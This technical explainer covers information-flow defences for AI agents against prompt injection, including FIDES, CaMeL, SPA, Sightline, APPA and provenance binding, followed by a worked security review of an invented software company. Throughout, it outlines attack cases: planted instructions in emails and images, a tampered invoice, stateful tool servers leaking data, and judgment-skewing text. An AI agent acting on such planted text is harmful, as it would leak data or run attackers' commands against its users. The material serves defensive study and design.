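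Denning's classes concern secrecy. Integrity needs the opposite rule, as in Biba's model. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, combine the two for AI agents. If one input has sensitivity c_1 and integrity i_1, and another has c_2 and i_2, anything derived from both has the label

(max(c_1, c_2), min(i_1, i_2))

A derived value is therefore as sensitive as its most sensitive input and only as reliable as its least reliable one.

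*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses sets of people as labels, as well as simple ranks. For confidentiality, the label lists everyone who may read the content. If Ann, Bob and Carla may read one document, and Bob, Carla and Dev may read another, only Bob and Carla may read a text based on both. For integrity, the label lists everyone who could have written the content, so the label for a text based on both documents includes everyone on either list.

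### An email, a summary and a command

Suppose a supplier emails a developer about a failed installation. The developer asks an agent to summarise the email and fix the problem. The email recommends a command, and the agent has shell access. The host has already given the email a first label, based on who could have written it.

| Step | Inputs | Integrity of the result | Sensitivity of the result |
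|---|---|---|---|
| Read the email | The supplier's text | Low | High, because the mailbox is private |
| Summarise it | The developer's request and the email | Low | High |
| Write a command | The request and the summary | Low | High |

If the shell accepts only high-integrity commands, the host refuses this one, even though the agent wrote the summary itself and the command looks like a routine repair. Because the summary has high sensitivity, the agent also cannot post it on a public page.

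Labels have to track the decisions that content influences as well as the text copied from it. Denning distinguishes explicit flows, in which a program copies or computes a value, from implicit flows, in which a value determines whether something happens. Suppose the developer had given the agent a fixed command to run only if the email reported a failure. The supplier couldn't change the command but could still decide whether it ran.

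An ordinary program's code shows which inputs can affect a result, but a language model has no such code, so the cautious rule is to treat everything in its context as an input.

### FIDES: labels and hidden variables

Costa and colleagues, a team at Microsoft, built this rule into an agent planner called FIDES. In the simplest design they describe, the host keeps one label for the whole conversation and updates it with every tool result. It then applies two policies to each call the model proposes:

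- A consequential call may go ahead only if trusted content alone determined the choice of tool and all its arguments.
- A call that sends data may go ahead only if everyone who would receive the data is allowed to read it.

This is safe, but after reading one outside email the agent can't take any consequential action for the rest of the conversation, even one the user explicitly requested. FIDES avoids this by hiding the email from the model that chooses the actions. Suppose a user asks the agent to summarize their three latest emails and send the summary to a colleague on Slack.

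1. The planner, which is the model that chooses tool calls, requests the emails.
2. The host finds that the emails would worsen the conversation's label. It stores them in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name.
3. The planner asks a second, quarantined model to summarise the variable. This model has no tools, and its answer goes into another hidden variable.
4. The planner calls the messaging tool with the colleague's name, taken from the user's request, and the name of the summary variable.
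5. The host checks the labels, inserts the summary and sends the message.

For this tool, the policy can require a trusted recipient while accepting an untrusted message. Planted text might distort the summary but can't redirect it to someone else. If the planner tried to pass the summary to a shell as a command, the host would refuse because the argument is untrusted.

FIDES hides a result only if showing it would worsen the conversation's label, so the planner can still read trusted results. When the planner needs a fact from a hidden email, it can ask the quarantined model and restrict the answer to a fixed format. A yes-or-no answer gives an attacker control of only one bit. FIDES records the format in the label, so a policy can let a yes or no from an untrusted email influence an action while rejecting free text. Even one bit is a serious risk if the question is whether to pay an invoice,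 rather than whether the email mentions a meeting.

The formal guarantee for secrecy covers only explicit flows, so someone who can see which tools the agent calls may still infer something about the secret data it read. Costa and colleagues accept this because preventing it would mean blocking almost every publicly visible action after the agent had read anything confidential. They also assume that the user's messages, the standing instructions and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, so the design doesn't cover tool poisoning. The design also depends on someone supplying accurate labels and suitable policies.

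FIDES stopped every attack on AgentDojo, the benchmark Zhang and colleagues used for AgentSentry, when its policies were on. With the policies off, attacks worked against every planner in the study, including FIDES, so hiding the text wasn't enough by itself. With the policies on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. With the policies off, its extra machinery reduced completed tasks by 6.3%.

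### CaMeL: a plan made before reading

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces both FIDES and CaMeL to Willison's dual LLM pattern of 2023, in which one model plans and another reads untrusted text. FIDES can choose its next action after each tool result. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, settles the plan before it fetches anything. Girrens and Wang describe how it works:

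1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but no outside content, and turns it into a program.
2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs information from an email or web page, it passes the text to a quarantined model, which can't change the program.
4. Each value carries a record of its origin and of who may receive it. Before every tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a policy for that tool.

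A request to summarise the supplier's email becomes a program that fetches the email, summarises it and displays the summary. The command recommended in the email cannot become part of that program. If the developer had asked the agent to run whatever the email recommended, the program would include a shell call, and only the shell's policy could block that call.

CaMeL guarantees that outside text can't add steps to the plan or change their order, and its policies restrict what data each step may use. In *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) credit it with fully enforcing both kinds of protection if the tools are trustworthy. Girrens and Wang point out that somebody has to write a policy for each tool, and that a gap in any policy weakens the guarantee.

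Girrens and Wang also tested a plan-first design similar to CaMeL but with no label checks. On AgentDojo, it completed 53.0% of the tasks, and 0.4% of attacks succeeded. These results give a rough idea of what planning in advance achieves.

### SPA: remembering without rereading

A plan made from the user's request protects only that request, but many agents keep what they learn for later. Girrens and Wang published SPA for such agents in August. In their example, a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice from Acme and remember the details. An attacker has changed the account number and added a planted instruction. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice they discussed.

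On Tuesday, the planner needs to know that the invoice stored on Monday has to be paid, but reading the invoice would expose it to the planted instruction. SPA stores each result with a label and a description. The planner sees only the description, which it wrote itself before any tool ran. It can therefore plan to retrieve the Acme invoice and pass the account number to the payment tool without seeing the number or the instruction.

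The host then checks the whole plan before running any of it. Retrieving the invoice restores Monday's low-integrity label, so if the payment tool requires high integrity, the host rejects the plan. This blocks payment to the false account number, even though the number contains no instruction for a model to resist.

To make the check possible, SPA restricts plans to six kinds of step: retrieving a stored result, calling a tool, asking a quarantined model, displaying something, branching on a condition and repeating steps. For each step, the host calculates

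label of the step = label of its inputs ⊔ label of the conditions that led to it

where ⊔ is the combining rule above. The second part covers implicit flows. If a plan runs a fixed repair command only when an email reports a failure, the command step takes on the email's low integrity, and the host refuses it if the shell requires more. FIDES could allow the same step on the strength of a yes-or-no answer.

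If a plan fails the check, SPA abandons the request. It doesn't let the planner try again, because repeated revisions could eventually get an unsafe plan past the check.

The team tested SPA with GPT-5.4 nano on AgentDojo's 97 tasks and on a new version that splits each task into several requests. The single-request test included 949 attack runs for each setup.

| Set-up | Requests | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success |
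|---|---|---|---|
| Plan first, no label checks | Single | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| Plan first, with label checks | Single | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Plan first, no label checks | Several | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Plan first, with label checks | Several | 35.3% | 0.2% |

In the single-request test, the label checks prevented four successful attacks, all on the same banking task, and cut the share of completed tasks by 24 percentage points. About half of all runs ended because the plan would have passed outside data to a tool that required higher integrity. That is often exactly what the user wants, since paying an invoice means using an account number that somebody else supplied. (In the last row, the benchmark counted two attacks as successful although SPA had rejected the plan, so the true rate may be zero.)

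These figures probably understate the labels' value. The test attacks mostly plant instructions, which an agent following a plan made in advance already ignores, and Girrens and Wang acknowledge that they hardly test delayed attacks like the one on the invoice. The low rates may also be partly due to the model, since the study includes no undefended agent for comparison. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) left AgentDojo out of their tests in *APPA* because frontier models resisted its attacks without any defence.

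Hiding stored values from the planner reduced task completion much less than the label checks did. Without label checks, letting the planner see the values raised completion only from 62.5% to 65.9%, and attack success from 0.3% to 0.6%. With the checks on, the agent found and reused an earlier result in 89.9% of the cases where one was available.

SPA can also hide the installed tools' descriptions from the planner to protect against tool poisoning. The planner then describes the tools it needs, and the host looks for matches. In this mode, about three-quarters of runs failed because the host found no match, and only 14.1% of single-request tasks succeeded even without label checks. SPA depends on a trustworthy user request and on correct labels and tool policies.

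### Label creep

The combining rule can only make a label more restrictive. In an agent's session, reading one outside email can cause everything the agent writes afterwards to be marked untrusted, including a summary of ten documents written by colleagues. Early military computer systems had the same problem. A document took on the highest secrecy level of anything open at the time, so someone who checked a spelling while writing a secret report could cause a public dictionary to be labelled secret.

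Label creep is the spread of labels to results that the labelled content didn't affect. In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often it happens in open-source programs that call language models. Between 12% and 14% of the inputs had no visible effect on the output, so the cautious rule was right about roughly seven inputs in eight. But in a long session, each wrongly labelled output becomes the input to another step, so the errors build up.

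Sightline removes some of these labels by examining the model's attention.

1. After a model call, Sightline records how much attention the output paid to each input.
2. A classifier, trained on calls with known answers, decides which inputs the output actually used.
3. A threshold, set on separate calls, limits how many real uses the classifier misses on average.
4. The host drops the labels of inputs that the classifier considers unused.

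The second step is necessary because a model can attend to text without using it. Xu and colleagues proved that small changes to an input can affect the output only through attention, but also that text receiving very little attention can still have a decisive effect. Sightline can therefore guarantee a low average rate of misses, but not that it will never drop a label that matters.

The team tested Sightline on an agent running Qwen3-8B under attack in AgentDojo, with the threshold set to miss at most 5% of real uses. Sightline removed 50.0% of the label creep, compared with 38.3% for the best of seven alternatives. The test included 34 calls that carried out an attack, and none got through under a policy like that of FIDES, which blocks any call that has side effects and carries an untrusted label.

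That is encouraging, but no failures in 34 calls is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 8%. The promised limit also holds only if new calls resemble those used to set the threshold, and attackers have an incentive to write text that makes them differ. Xu and colleagues' proof about faint attention suggests that an attacker could plant text that affects a command while appearing unused. An organisation might reasonably use Sightline to decide whether an agent may post a comment, but keep the cautious rule for shell commands.

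Sightline adds 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call. It also works for closed models, because an open model can process the recorded text in their place with about the same accuracy.

### Tools that nobody has labelled

All these designs need a label for every tool's results, but MCP's optional hints rarely provide a usable one. An organisation could treat unlabelled results as untrusted, which adds to label creep, or as trusted, which an attacker could exploit.

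Kravchenko and colleagues' system, APPA, marks such results "Unknown" and puts off the decision. The session's label then consists of the level the host has established so far and a list of the sources it hasn't resolved. The agent can go on reading and summarising, but when it proposes a call that requires a certain integrity or a certain audience, the host has to resolve each unknown source with a cast, a check that the organisation registered in advance. If no cast applies or the cast fails, the host refuses the call.

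If a company connects its wiki without labelling it, the agent can still summarise the pages freely. If the agent then tries to use a summary to change a database, a cast could look up who can edit those pages. Each cast has a ceiling on the labels it can assign, so one limited to low integrity can never label a page trustworthy. The proof that this is safe assumes that no cast gives a more favourable label than a complete review of the source would.

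APPA can also keep outside text out of the main conversation. The agent opens a child branch, which starts with a copy of the conversation and its label, and reads a public issue there. The branch can return only a fixed form, such as a ticket number and a severity chosen from a list, and the host discards the rest. A planted instruction could still make the branch report the wrong severity, so the organisation decides whether to treat the returned values as trusted.

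When the host refuses a call, it lists the routes still permitted, such as opening a branch or asking for approval of that exact call. With APPA and GPT-5.6 Luna, the agent completed 88% of a set of corporate tasks. The completion rate fell to 56.5% without child branches and 35.0% without the suggested routes.

Across 1,320 runs with three models, no attack succeeded. The agents completed 64.2% to 76.7% of the tasks on an established security benchmark and 87% to 91% of the corporate tasks, depending on the model and prompt. The runs repeated only 44 task designs, so they are weaker evidence than runs of 1,320 different tasks would be. On the corporate tasks, 26% to 35% of attacks succeeded against two versions of FIDES that the team set up for comparison. Those versions had no rules on details such as the exact recipient of a document, so the gap shows how much security depends on the written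 policies and is weak evidence about FIDES itself.

### Keeping labels out of the agent's hands

If an agent carries the labels for its data, it can be misled into attaching a good label to bad data. *Agentic AI Defense* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026) describes provenance binding, which prevents this by putting the labels under the control of a trusted layer that handles every MCP call.

Their example is a company logo in an email signature, with an instruction hidden in the image. A text filter misses it because the instruction becomes text only when one of the agent's tools decodes the image. The MCP layer marks the output of every decoding tool as untrusted and signs that record with a key the agents never receive. It also keeps a ledger of what has entered each agent's context. Before a critical call, the layer checks this ledger and ignores whatever the agent says about its data.

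The team simulated a compromised agent that had obtained a genuine "trusted" label by reading a harmless configuration file. The hidden instruction prompted the agent to make a call that exports secrets, and the agent attached the label to that call. The signature was valid, so a signature check alone let the call through, but the layer blocked it because the ledger showed that untrusted text had entered the agent's context. Signatures are still useful when another system receives the label but can't access the ledger.

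With no defence, all 24 of the team's hidden instructions caused a leak. A keyword filter reduced that to 15, and provenance binding reduced it to zero. Provenance binding applies a fixed rule and never examines the wording of an instruction, so testing more wordings would add little. The rule also blocked a third of the legitimate tasks until the team added an audited way to upgrade specific content to trusted status, a form of endorsement.

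The protection works only if every message between agents passes through the layer. If one agent paraphrases the hidden instruction and sends it to a second agent by a different route, the message arrives without its label.

### When the next step depends on the outside text

In an example from Costa and colleagues, forwarding three emails takes the same steps whatever the emails contain. In a context-dependent task, such as fixing the errors in a Sentry queue, the steps depend on what the agent reads. A plan made in advance can repeat a step for every error, but it can't include a repair that nobody has worked out yet.

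Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, gives outside text authority over some parts of a tool call but not others. For example, a build log may be used to identify the file that failed, but not to choose the tool, mark a change as approved or trigger a retry. Trusted code checks that the file path from the log is valid for the project, then releases it for use in one particular argument. If the agent puts the same path anywhere else that could affect the action, the host rejects the call.

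This works well for a file name, a date or a choice from a short list, but not for a patch, a database query or a shell command, because their text determines what happens. For these, Santos-Grueiro requires a separate authorisation of the exact effect, which the agent can't reuse for a different action. In 400 code-repair runs, the agent completed 231 tasks safely, and no unauthorised action got through. But a program or person has to judge whether each patch is acceptable, and the guarantee doesn't cover the quality of that judgment.

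Labels can therefore identify the supplier's command, but they can't make it safe to run. Checking the format of an arbitrary command from an outsider can't make it trustworthy. Someone has to approve that exact command, or the agent has to run it on a machine where it can do no harm.

### Text that misleads without giving orders

Suppose an editor asks an agent to review a research paper that claims leading experts consider it the best work in its field. The agent writes a glowing review. It followed no planted instruction and made only the tool calls the editor wanted, so neither CaMeL nor FIDES would block anything.

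Qu and colleagues use this example to define what they call judgment integrity. Let q be the user's request, d the material the agent has to read, and J(q, d) its verdict. If an attacker adds text δ that is irrelevant to the task, the verdict should stay the same:

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

Here ⊕ means adding the text to the material. The definition is hard to enforce because somebody has to decide what is irrelevant. Praise from experts shouldn't affect a review of a paper's methods, but it may be a good reason to choose one product over another. Qu and colleagues examined eleven defences and found that none fully covers all four of their requirements, which also include honest tools. CaMeL does not protect judgment integrity.

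A false error report that blames a working component causes the same problem. Labels can still limit the damage, because the agent's diagnosis inherits the report's low-integrity label and the host can stop the agent from removing the component without approval. But the person who approves the change may have only the false diagnosis to judge it by.

### A server that remembers

The label on a tool's reply usually depends on which tool it is and what the agent sent it. This assumes that the reply depends only on the current call. But a local MCP server usually keeps running for the whole session, so it can store data from one call and return it in a later one.

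In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) describe trying this in November on CaMeL's published interpreter, using hand-written plans. The first call gave a tool the text of a private email. The second call contained nothing private, but the tool returned the email's text in its reply. In both normal and strict mode, CaMeL labelled the reply public and allowed the agent to send it to an untrusted recipient. When the plan tried to send the email's text directly, CaMeL refused. The attack works only if whoever set up the system has declared that the tool has no side effects, a claim CaMeL cannot check.

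An honest server can cause the same problem with integrity. If a note-taking tool saves a stranger's text without its label, the text comes back with the integrity level of whichever colleague asks for it.

Code signing doesn't help, because a signature on a release proves who published those exact bytes, not what the program does with the data it receives. Aun and colleagues built a signed tool that extracts text from documents using an approved outside service. It extracted the text, but it also kept confidential documents from earlier calls and added them to its next request to that service. In their tests, MCPGuard-Dynamic, a defence from Meta that restricts where a server may send data, blocked an attempt to contact an unapproved address but missed this leak in every trial because the service's address was approved.

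Careful review before installation can fail even when the code hides nothing. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a mail tool that always sends whatever text the model gives it. The code is the same whether the tool's written instructions have the model use a fixed template or include a password from the conversation. The paper proves that if a review can't distinguish a safe version from a leaking one, it can't justify removing the runtime checks for either. The paper's system, also called PACE, checks each call immediately before it runs. It had the lowest attack success rate, or tied for it, in 76 of 79 comparisons. The full formal guarantee applies to a stricter version that wasn't tested, because the tested version can restore some calls that one of its checks has blocked.

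Aun and colleagues' own remedy, germline execution, controls what the program can see instead of trying to judge its code:

1. The host starts the tool in a clean process that never receives user data.
2. For each call, it groups the destinations according to what they may see, and makes a copy of the clean process for each group.
3. Each copy receives only the data that its destinations may see.
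4. The host discards the copies when the call ends. Anything the tool needs to remember goes into storage outside the copies, where it keeps its label.

Hidden code still runs, but it holds only data that its destination is already allowed to receive. The team ran 51 attack cases three times each under several defences.

| Defence | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| Signature checks only | 74.5% |
| Signatures and labels on each reply | 70.6% |
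| The same, with restricted files and destinations | 33.3% |
| The same, with a fresh process for every call | 9.8% |
| Germline execution | 0% |

Labels on replies made little difference because most of the leaks went from the tool to an outside address without passing through the agent. The team wrote all the attacks itself, so the table is better evidence of which kinds of leak each defence misses than of how often such leaks occur. Calls that needed only one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds.

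The host can copy only a program that runs on its own machine. For a server run by another company, Aun and colleagues assume that any reply may contain anything the agent has already sent to that server, and they label the reply accordingly. This stopped the leaks in their test, but it brought back label creep. The host blocked three public posts that used replies from a well-behaved remote tool, compared with one under ordinary labels.

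## Carrying out a review, with a worked example

Fernway is an invented company whose 20 developers make booking software for hotels. Their coding agent reads an error tracker, the public repository that holds the software's code, the internal chat, a database of support tickets and the web. It also has a shell on the developer's laptop, and everything is available in one session. Fernway's security team reviews the agent in eight steps:

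1. List the integrations.
2. List the data sources behind each integration.
3. Find out who can write to every free-text field.
4. Give each source an integrity level and a sensitivity.
5. List everything the agent can do in the same session.
6. Choose controls.
7. Test the controls.
8. Decide which changes will trigger a new review.

### Finding the sources and their writers

Asking each team what it uses would probably produce an incomplete list of integrations. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, reports that at most of the companies it talked to, developers had connected a dozen servers to their coding agents before the platform team could ask about them. Fernway therefore collects the MCP configuration files from its laptops and scans its network for servers. The NSA recommends regular scans of this kind, along with an inventory of every agent and tool, including versions and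 patch histories.

The team finds that the five integrations cover ten sources. For each free-text field, the team asks who can create it, who can edit it and which programs copy text into it. It also tries to write to each source from an account with no staff permissions, because a settings page may not show every way to add text.

Three sources that looked internal contain text from outsiders. Server errors include whatever a hotel guest typed into a form. A bot copies customers' emails into a chat channel. Developers paste logs and customer messages into the engineering channels, and the chat service records the developers as the authors.

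Fernway rates each source's integrity as high or low. Integrity is high if only staff could have written the text, or if staff reviewed the text in its current form. Otherwise it is low, including when the team can't determine who the writers are. Sensitivity is high if the text could include customer data or company secrets.

In the original session, text from any source can influence every action: running commands, editing files and making web requests. Fernway replaces that session with three:

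- The **private reading session** can read errors, chat and tickets. It has no shell, no web access and no way to change anything.
- The **public reading session** can read the web and outsiders' contributions to the repository. It has no shell and no private data.
- The **acting session** can edit a copy of the main branch and run commands in a container, an isolated environment that Fernway deletes afterwards. It can't read any of the low-integrity sources.

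| Source | Service operator | Possible writers | Integrity | Sensitivity | Decision | Actions still reachable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser errors | Error-tracking company | Anyone who copies the public key | Low | High | Private reading | Report to the developer |
| Server errors | Error-tracking company | Fernway's software, quoting guests | Low | High | Private reading | Report to the developer |
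| Issues and comments | Code host | Anyone with an account | Low | Low | Public reading | Report, web requests |
| Open pull requests | Code host | Anyone with an account | Low | Low | Public reading, as text only | Report, web requests |
| Main branch | Code host | Staff, and outsiders whose changes staff reviewed | High | Low | Acting | Edits and commands in the container |
| Engineering channels | Chat company | Staff, who paste outside text | Low | High | Private reading | Report to the developer |
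| Support channel | Chat company | Customers, through a bot | Low | High | Private reading | Report to the developer |
| Customers' messages in tickets | Fernway | Customers | Low | High | Private reading | Report to the developer |
| Contract records in the ticket database | Fernway | Finance staff | High | High | Withhold, because no coding task needs them | None |
| Web pages | Each site's owner | Anyone | Low | Low | Public reading | Report, web requests |

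The level in the integrity column does not depend on who operates the source. Fernway runs the ticket database itself, but customers' messages there still get the lowest level.

### Counting the routes to a command

Eight of the ten sources can contain outsiders' text. In the original session, that text could lead to a command in three ways. The agent could run a command in the shell, or it could edit a file that a test or build runs later. Both of these work from all eight sources. A pull request could also contain a server definition that the host starts as soon as a developer opens the branch. The total is

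8 × 2 + 1 = 17 routes

| How the command runs | Routes before | Routes after, with no person involved | Routes after, through a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent uses the shell | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| The agent edits a file that runs later | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| The host starts a program from a pull request | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **17** | **0** | **16** |

The last route disappears because no session opens a stranger's branch as a project folder. The other 16 remain in a weaker form. A developer reads the report from a reading session and then writes a request for the acting session, so a convincing fake error could still mislead the developer into requesting the attacker's command as a fix. It would run in the container instead of on the laptop.

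The count doesn't measure how likely an attack is, and some of these routes are much easier to exploit than others. It also leaves out the packages Fernway's software depends on, because their code runs in the tests whether or not the company uses an agent.

### What each control stops and costs

Using separate sessions for reading and acting removes the automatic routes, as long as outside text doesn't pass between them. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), joint guidance from six cybersecurity agencies, recommends separate roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator", with strict controls on what passes from one agent to the next. In Tenet's test with Sentry's debugging tool, the second agent ran the attacker's code because it accepted the first agent's free-text advice.

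At Fernway, only a short form is passed on automatically. It contains an error number, a file, a line and a component chosen from a list. A program checks that the file exists on the main branch. The developer reads the agent's longer explanation on screen and describes the task in their own words. An outsider can still influence which file the developer looks at, but can't supply the wording of the request unless the developer copies it.

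This takes more time because the developer has to start a second session. The acting session also has no access to the original error message and can't look up documentation halfway through a repair. Some bugs will be hard to fix this way, and a developer may have to fix them without the agent.

Fernway uses two reading sessions because a single one would combine outsiders' text, private tickets and web access, which is Willison's lethal trifecta. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025) recommends splitting work so that each part lacks at least one of the three. Fernway also displays the private session's report as plain text, so that the agent can't leak a ticket through an image URL.

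Narrow credentials limit what a misled agent can read or change. The private session's database account can read each ticket's message, date and product, but not the customer's contact details. The NSA describes the opposite arrangement in GitHub's MCP server, where users gave the tools access to all their repositories, public and private. Narrow accounts alone don't stop a command from running. They also take work to set up for each tool, and a developer has to look up the missing details when a bug depends on them.

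The container protects the laptop. It holds no home directory, SSH keys or cloud credentials, as Willison also recommends for any agent that might attract an attacker's attention. A hostile program therefore has little to steal and can't persist after the session. Fernway has to maintain the container's software and a test database with invented bookings. The container can't prevent the agent from putting the attacker's code into the finished patch, so a second developer reviews every patch before merging it.

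Network limits reduce some of the risks that the container leaves. The acting session can connect only to Fernway's own store of approved packages, through a proxy that blocks all other destinations. This stops the session from downloading an attacker's package and stops the program from uploading anything it finds. However, somebody has to approve each new package before the agent can use it. The list of destinations has to stay short, because any permitted site that accepts uploads could also receive stolen data.

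Checks on proposed commands are the least predictable control when a model performs them. Willison describes an August case in which Claude Code's Auto Mode, which uses a classifier to vet commands, allowed a malware process to start. Claude noticed the compromise and tried to stop the process, but the classifier blocked the clean-up command. One of Willison's readers pointed out that Claude hadn't followed any planted instruction, so this wasn't ordinary prompt injection. It still shows that a checker can both allow harmful commands and block useful ones. Fernway instead uses a few fixed rules, such as refusing any command that changes server definitions, and relies on the container for the rest.

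### Approval and fatigue

A person who approves every command could in theory stop all 17 routes without any of these changes. The difficulty is the number of prompts. Suppose each of Fernway's developers sees 50 prompts a day and works 220 days a year. Together they would answer

20 × 50 × 220 = 220,000 prompts a year

If five of those prompts were for an attacker's command, a developer would have to spot one hostile prompt in 44,000. Most developers would go years without seeing one, so they would have little reason to keep reading them carefully. According to Anthropic's figures, many users already turn the prompts off.

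In the new arrangement, ordinary commands run in the container without a prompt. Fernway asks for approval only when the agent wants to add a package or change the build settings. If that happens twice a week for each developer over 44 weeks, the total falls to 1,760 prompts a year, and the same five attacks would account for one prompt in 352. That is still rare, but each prompt now concerns a decision that a developer would expect to think about. The prompt shows either the package and its publisher or the changed lines.

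The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want a system's designers or operators, never the agent itself, to decide which actions need approval. They suggest requiring approval where mistakes could have serious consequences, for example before a system reset, an outgoing network connection or the deletion of critical records.

An MCP server can also request confirmation partway through a call. Before July, this required a connection that stayed open, which made it hard for servers that treat each request separately. The new version removes that requirement. In a statement that Model Context Protocol published with the new version, Supabase, a database company, welcomed the change as a way to check with the user before running a query that would delete data. The server is well placed to do this because it can determine what the query would delete. But the host doesn't control how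 often servers request confirmation, so an organisation with many integrations could end up with as many prompts as before.

### GitHub's architecture

GitHub Agentic Workflows run without a developer present, so they can't depend on somebody writing each request. GitHub's threat model assumes that an agent will try to read, change and send things it shouldn't. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes the stages of a run:

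1. The system checks the role of whoever triggered the workflow. It also cleans the text of the issue or comment involved, for example by removing links to unapproved sites and cutting anything beyond 0.5 MB.
2. The agent works in a container with read-only access to GitHub, and a firewall limits its connections to listed domains.
3. When the agent tries to post a comment or open a pull request, the system saves the proposed change instead of making it.
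4. After the agent has finished, a second AI agent with no write permissions inspects the saved changes for leaked secrets and malicious code. If it finds a threat, the workflow fails and nothing goes out.
5. Separate jobs make the changes that passed, each with only the permissions it needs.

Project owners can also limit the number of changes, for example to three pull requests per run. The keys for the model and the MCP servers stay in containers separate from the agent's. GitHub explains that an agent with a shell could otherwise search configuration files, logs and the memory of running processes for secrets, then publish them in an issue.

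Fernway's design keeps outside text away from the shell. GitHub's design lets the agent read outside text that passes the integrity filter and run shell commands in the same job, but limits what those commands can do. An attacker who gets a command to run in the agent's container still has to get past the firewall and the checks on proposed changes. GitHub's design is a good choice for unattended work because the agent can read an issue and test a repair in the same run.

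The AI inspector is probably the weakest of these protections. By default it uses the same AI engine as the first agent, and it reads files written by that agent, so text that misdirected the first agent might also misdirect the inspector. GitHub lets teams add conventional scanners at this stage, and the limits on permissions apply regardless of the inspector's result.

GitHub acknowledges a trade-off between security and usefulness, since coding agents need compilers, scripts and other software from the machine they run on. One setting gives the agent read-only access to most of those files but lets it write to the machine's home directory. That may be acceptable on a build machine that exists for a single run, but Fernway shouldn't copy this setting because the home directory on a developer's laptop often holds keys. GitHub also warns in its documentation that the proxy for model requests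 doesn't reliably distinguish the agent from other code in its container, so an attacker's program might be able to use the model at the project's expense even though it can't read the key.

### Testing the controls

Fernway first tests its controls without a model. A tester sends each forbidden call directly, for example by trying to reach an unlisted website from the acting session or start a shell from a reading session. If the call succeeds, the control is broken, even if the model might have reliably refused to make it. Because the controls are fixed rules, a few direct attempts can expose a fault that might take hundreds of attempts to find through a model.

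The team then plants harmless, marked text in each low-integrity source. If an agent acts on the text, it sends a request to an internal address that only records the visit. This test covers the whole chain and can reveal a route that the review missed. Finally, the team gives the new sessions a sample of last month's real bugs and compares the number of successful repairs with the number under the old arrangement, to see whether the controls make the agent less effective and by how much.

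Good logs make it possible to trace a bad command to a particular ticket. The NSA recommends recording every call's exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result. The Australian Signals Directorate adds that agents should have no write access to the logs.

David C suggests watching for failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several attempts to get an attack right. This could catch someone who experiments on Fernway's own agent, but not someone who practises on a private copy of the same coding assistant, as Tenet did. A log without failed calls is therefore weak evidence that nobody is preparing an attack.

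### When to review again

| Change | How Fernway notices | What it repeats |
|---|---|---|
| A developer wants a new integration | Only the security team can add one | Every step, for that integration and the sessions that would use it |
| A server changes its tools | A gateway compares the tools with an approved copy | Steps 5 to 7 |
| More people can write to a source | A weekly export of permissions and bot accounts | Steps 3 to 7 |
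| A new version of the host | Fernway tests updates before installing them | Steps 5 to 7 |
| A different model | Developers can't change the setting themselves | Step 7 |
| An agent acts on outside text | Logs, or a report from a developer | Every step |

Fernway needs to detect changed tools for the second row. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft design for a checkpoint between agents and servers, includes this feature.

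An update to the host can give existing text authority it didn't have before. When Claude Code began reading `AGENTS.md` files in September, a file it had previously ignored could become part of the model's instructions without anyone editing it. A review limited to changes in the data sources would have missed this.

Fernway also repeats the whole review once a year, because some changes won't trigger any of these alarms. For example, a developer might start pasting customer emails into a channel that used to contain only staff messages, without any change in permissions.

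### What official guidance recommends

Government and industry guidance covers the vetting of servers in much more detail than the authorship of what they return.

| Guidance | On servers and other components | On returned content |
|---|---|---|
| NSA, May 2026 | Choose maintained projects, audit their code, keep an inventory | Treat every output as untrusted, even from a vetted component |
| Six agencies, May 2026 | Keep a registry of trusted components, permit only approved tools and versions | Agents "should consider the trust level of data sources" |
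| David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025 | Doesn't cover server vetting | Reduce the model's privileges to those of the party whose content it reads |
| Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre | Keep an inventory and restrict who can add connectors | Treat web pages, emails, documents and tickets as untrusted |

Under the NSA's rule, vetting a service doesn't make the text it returns reliable. But the rule applies equally to a maintainer's issue and a stranger's, so it doesn't help an organisation decide which of them may influence a command. The paper comes closest to addressing who wrote the data in its advice on parameters, which is to block or restrict forwarding between components when the data's source is ambiguous or a user may have supplied it.

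The joint guidance, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May for the United States, mentions the trust level of sources, but its wording leaves the agent to judge that level. It would be safer for the host to apply the levels, because the agent is the part of the system that planted text can mislead. The agencies also recommend that agents show where the key parts of an answer came from, which would help a Fernway developer notice that a proposed fix came from a customer's ticket.

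David C's rule is the only one in the table that bases an agent's powers on who wrote the text. It doesn't explain how to identify the author, which Fernway does in the third step of its review. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre avoids the problem by labelling whole categories of content untrusted. This approach is easy to apply and would have given Fernway the right answer for tickets, but perhaps not for its server errors or chat.

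The agencies' advice also conflicts on filters. The NSA recommends scanning outputs for disallowed keywords, among other checks. David C is wary of blocking known bad phrases because attackers can reword them endlessly. The LogJack results support David C's view, since commercial filters missed nearly all the commands planted in realistic logs. Keyword scanning may catch careless attacks, but Fernway ignores it when counting routes.

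The joint guidance also contains a much stricter recommendation that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Fernway's original agent, which had access to both customers' tickets and a shell, would not meet it. The new sessions are easier to defend, although one of them still reads sensitive tickets.

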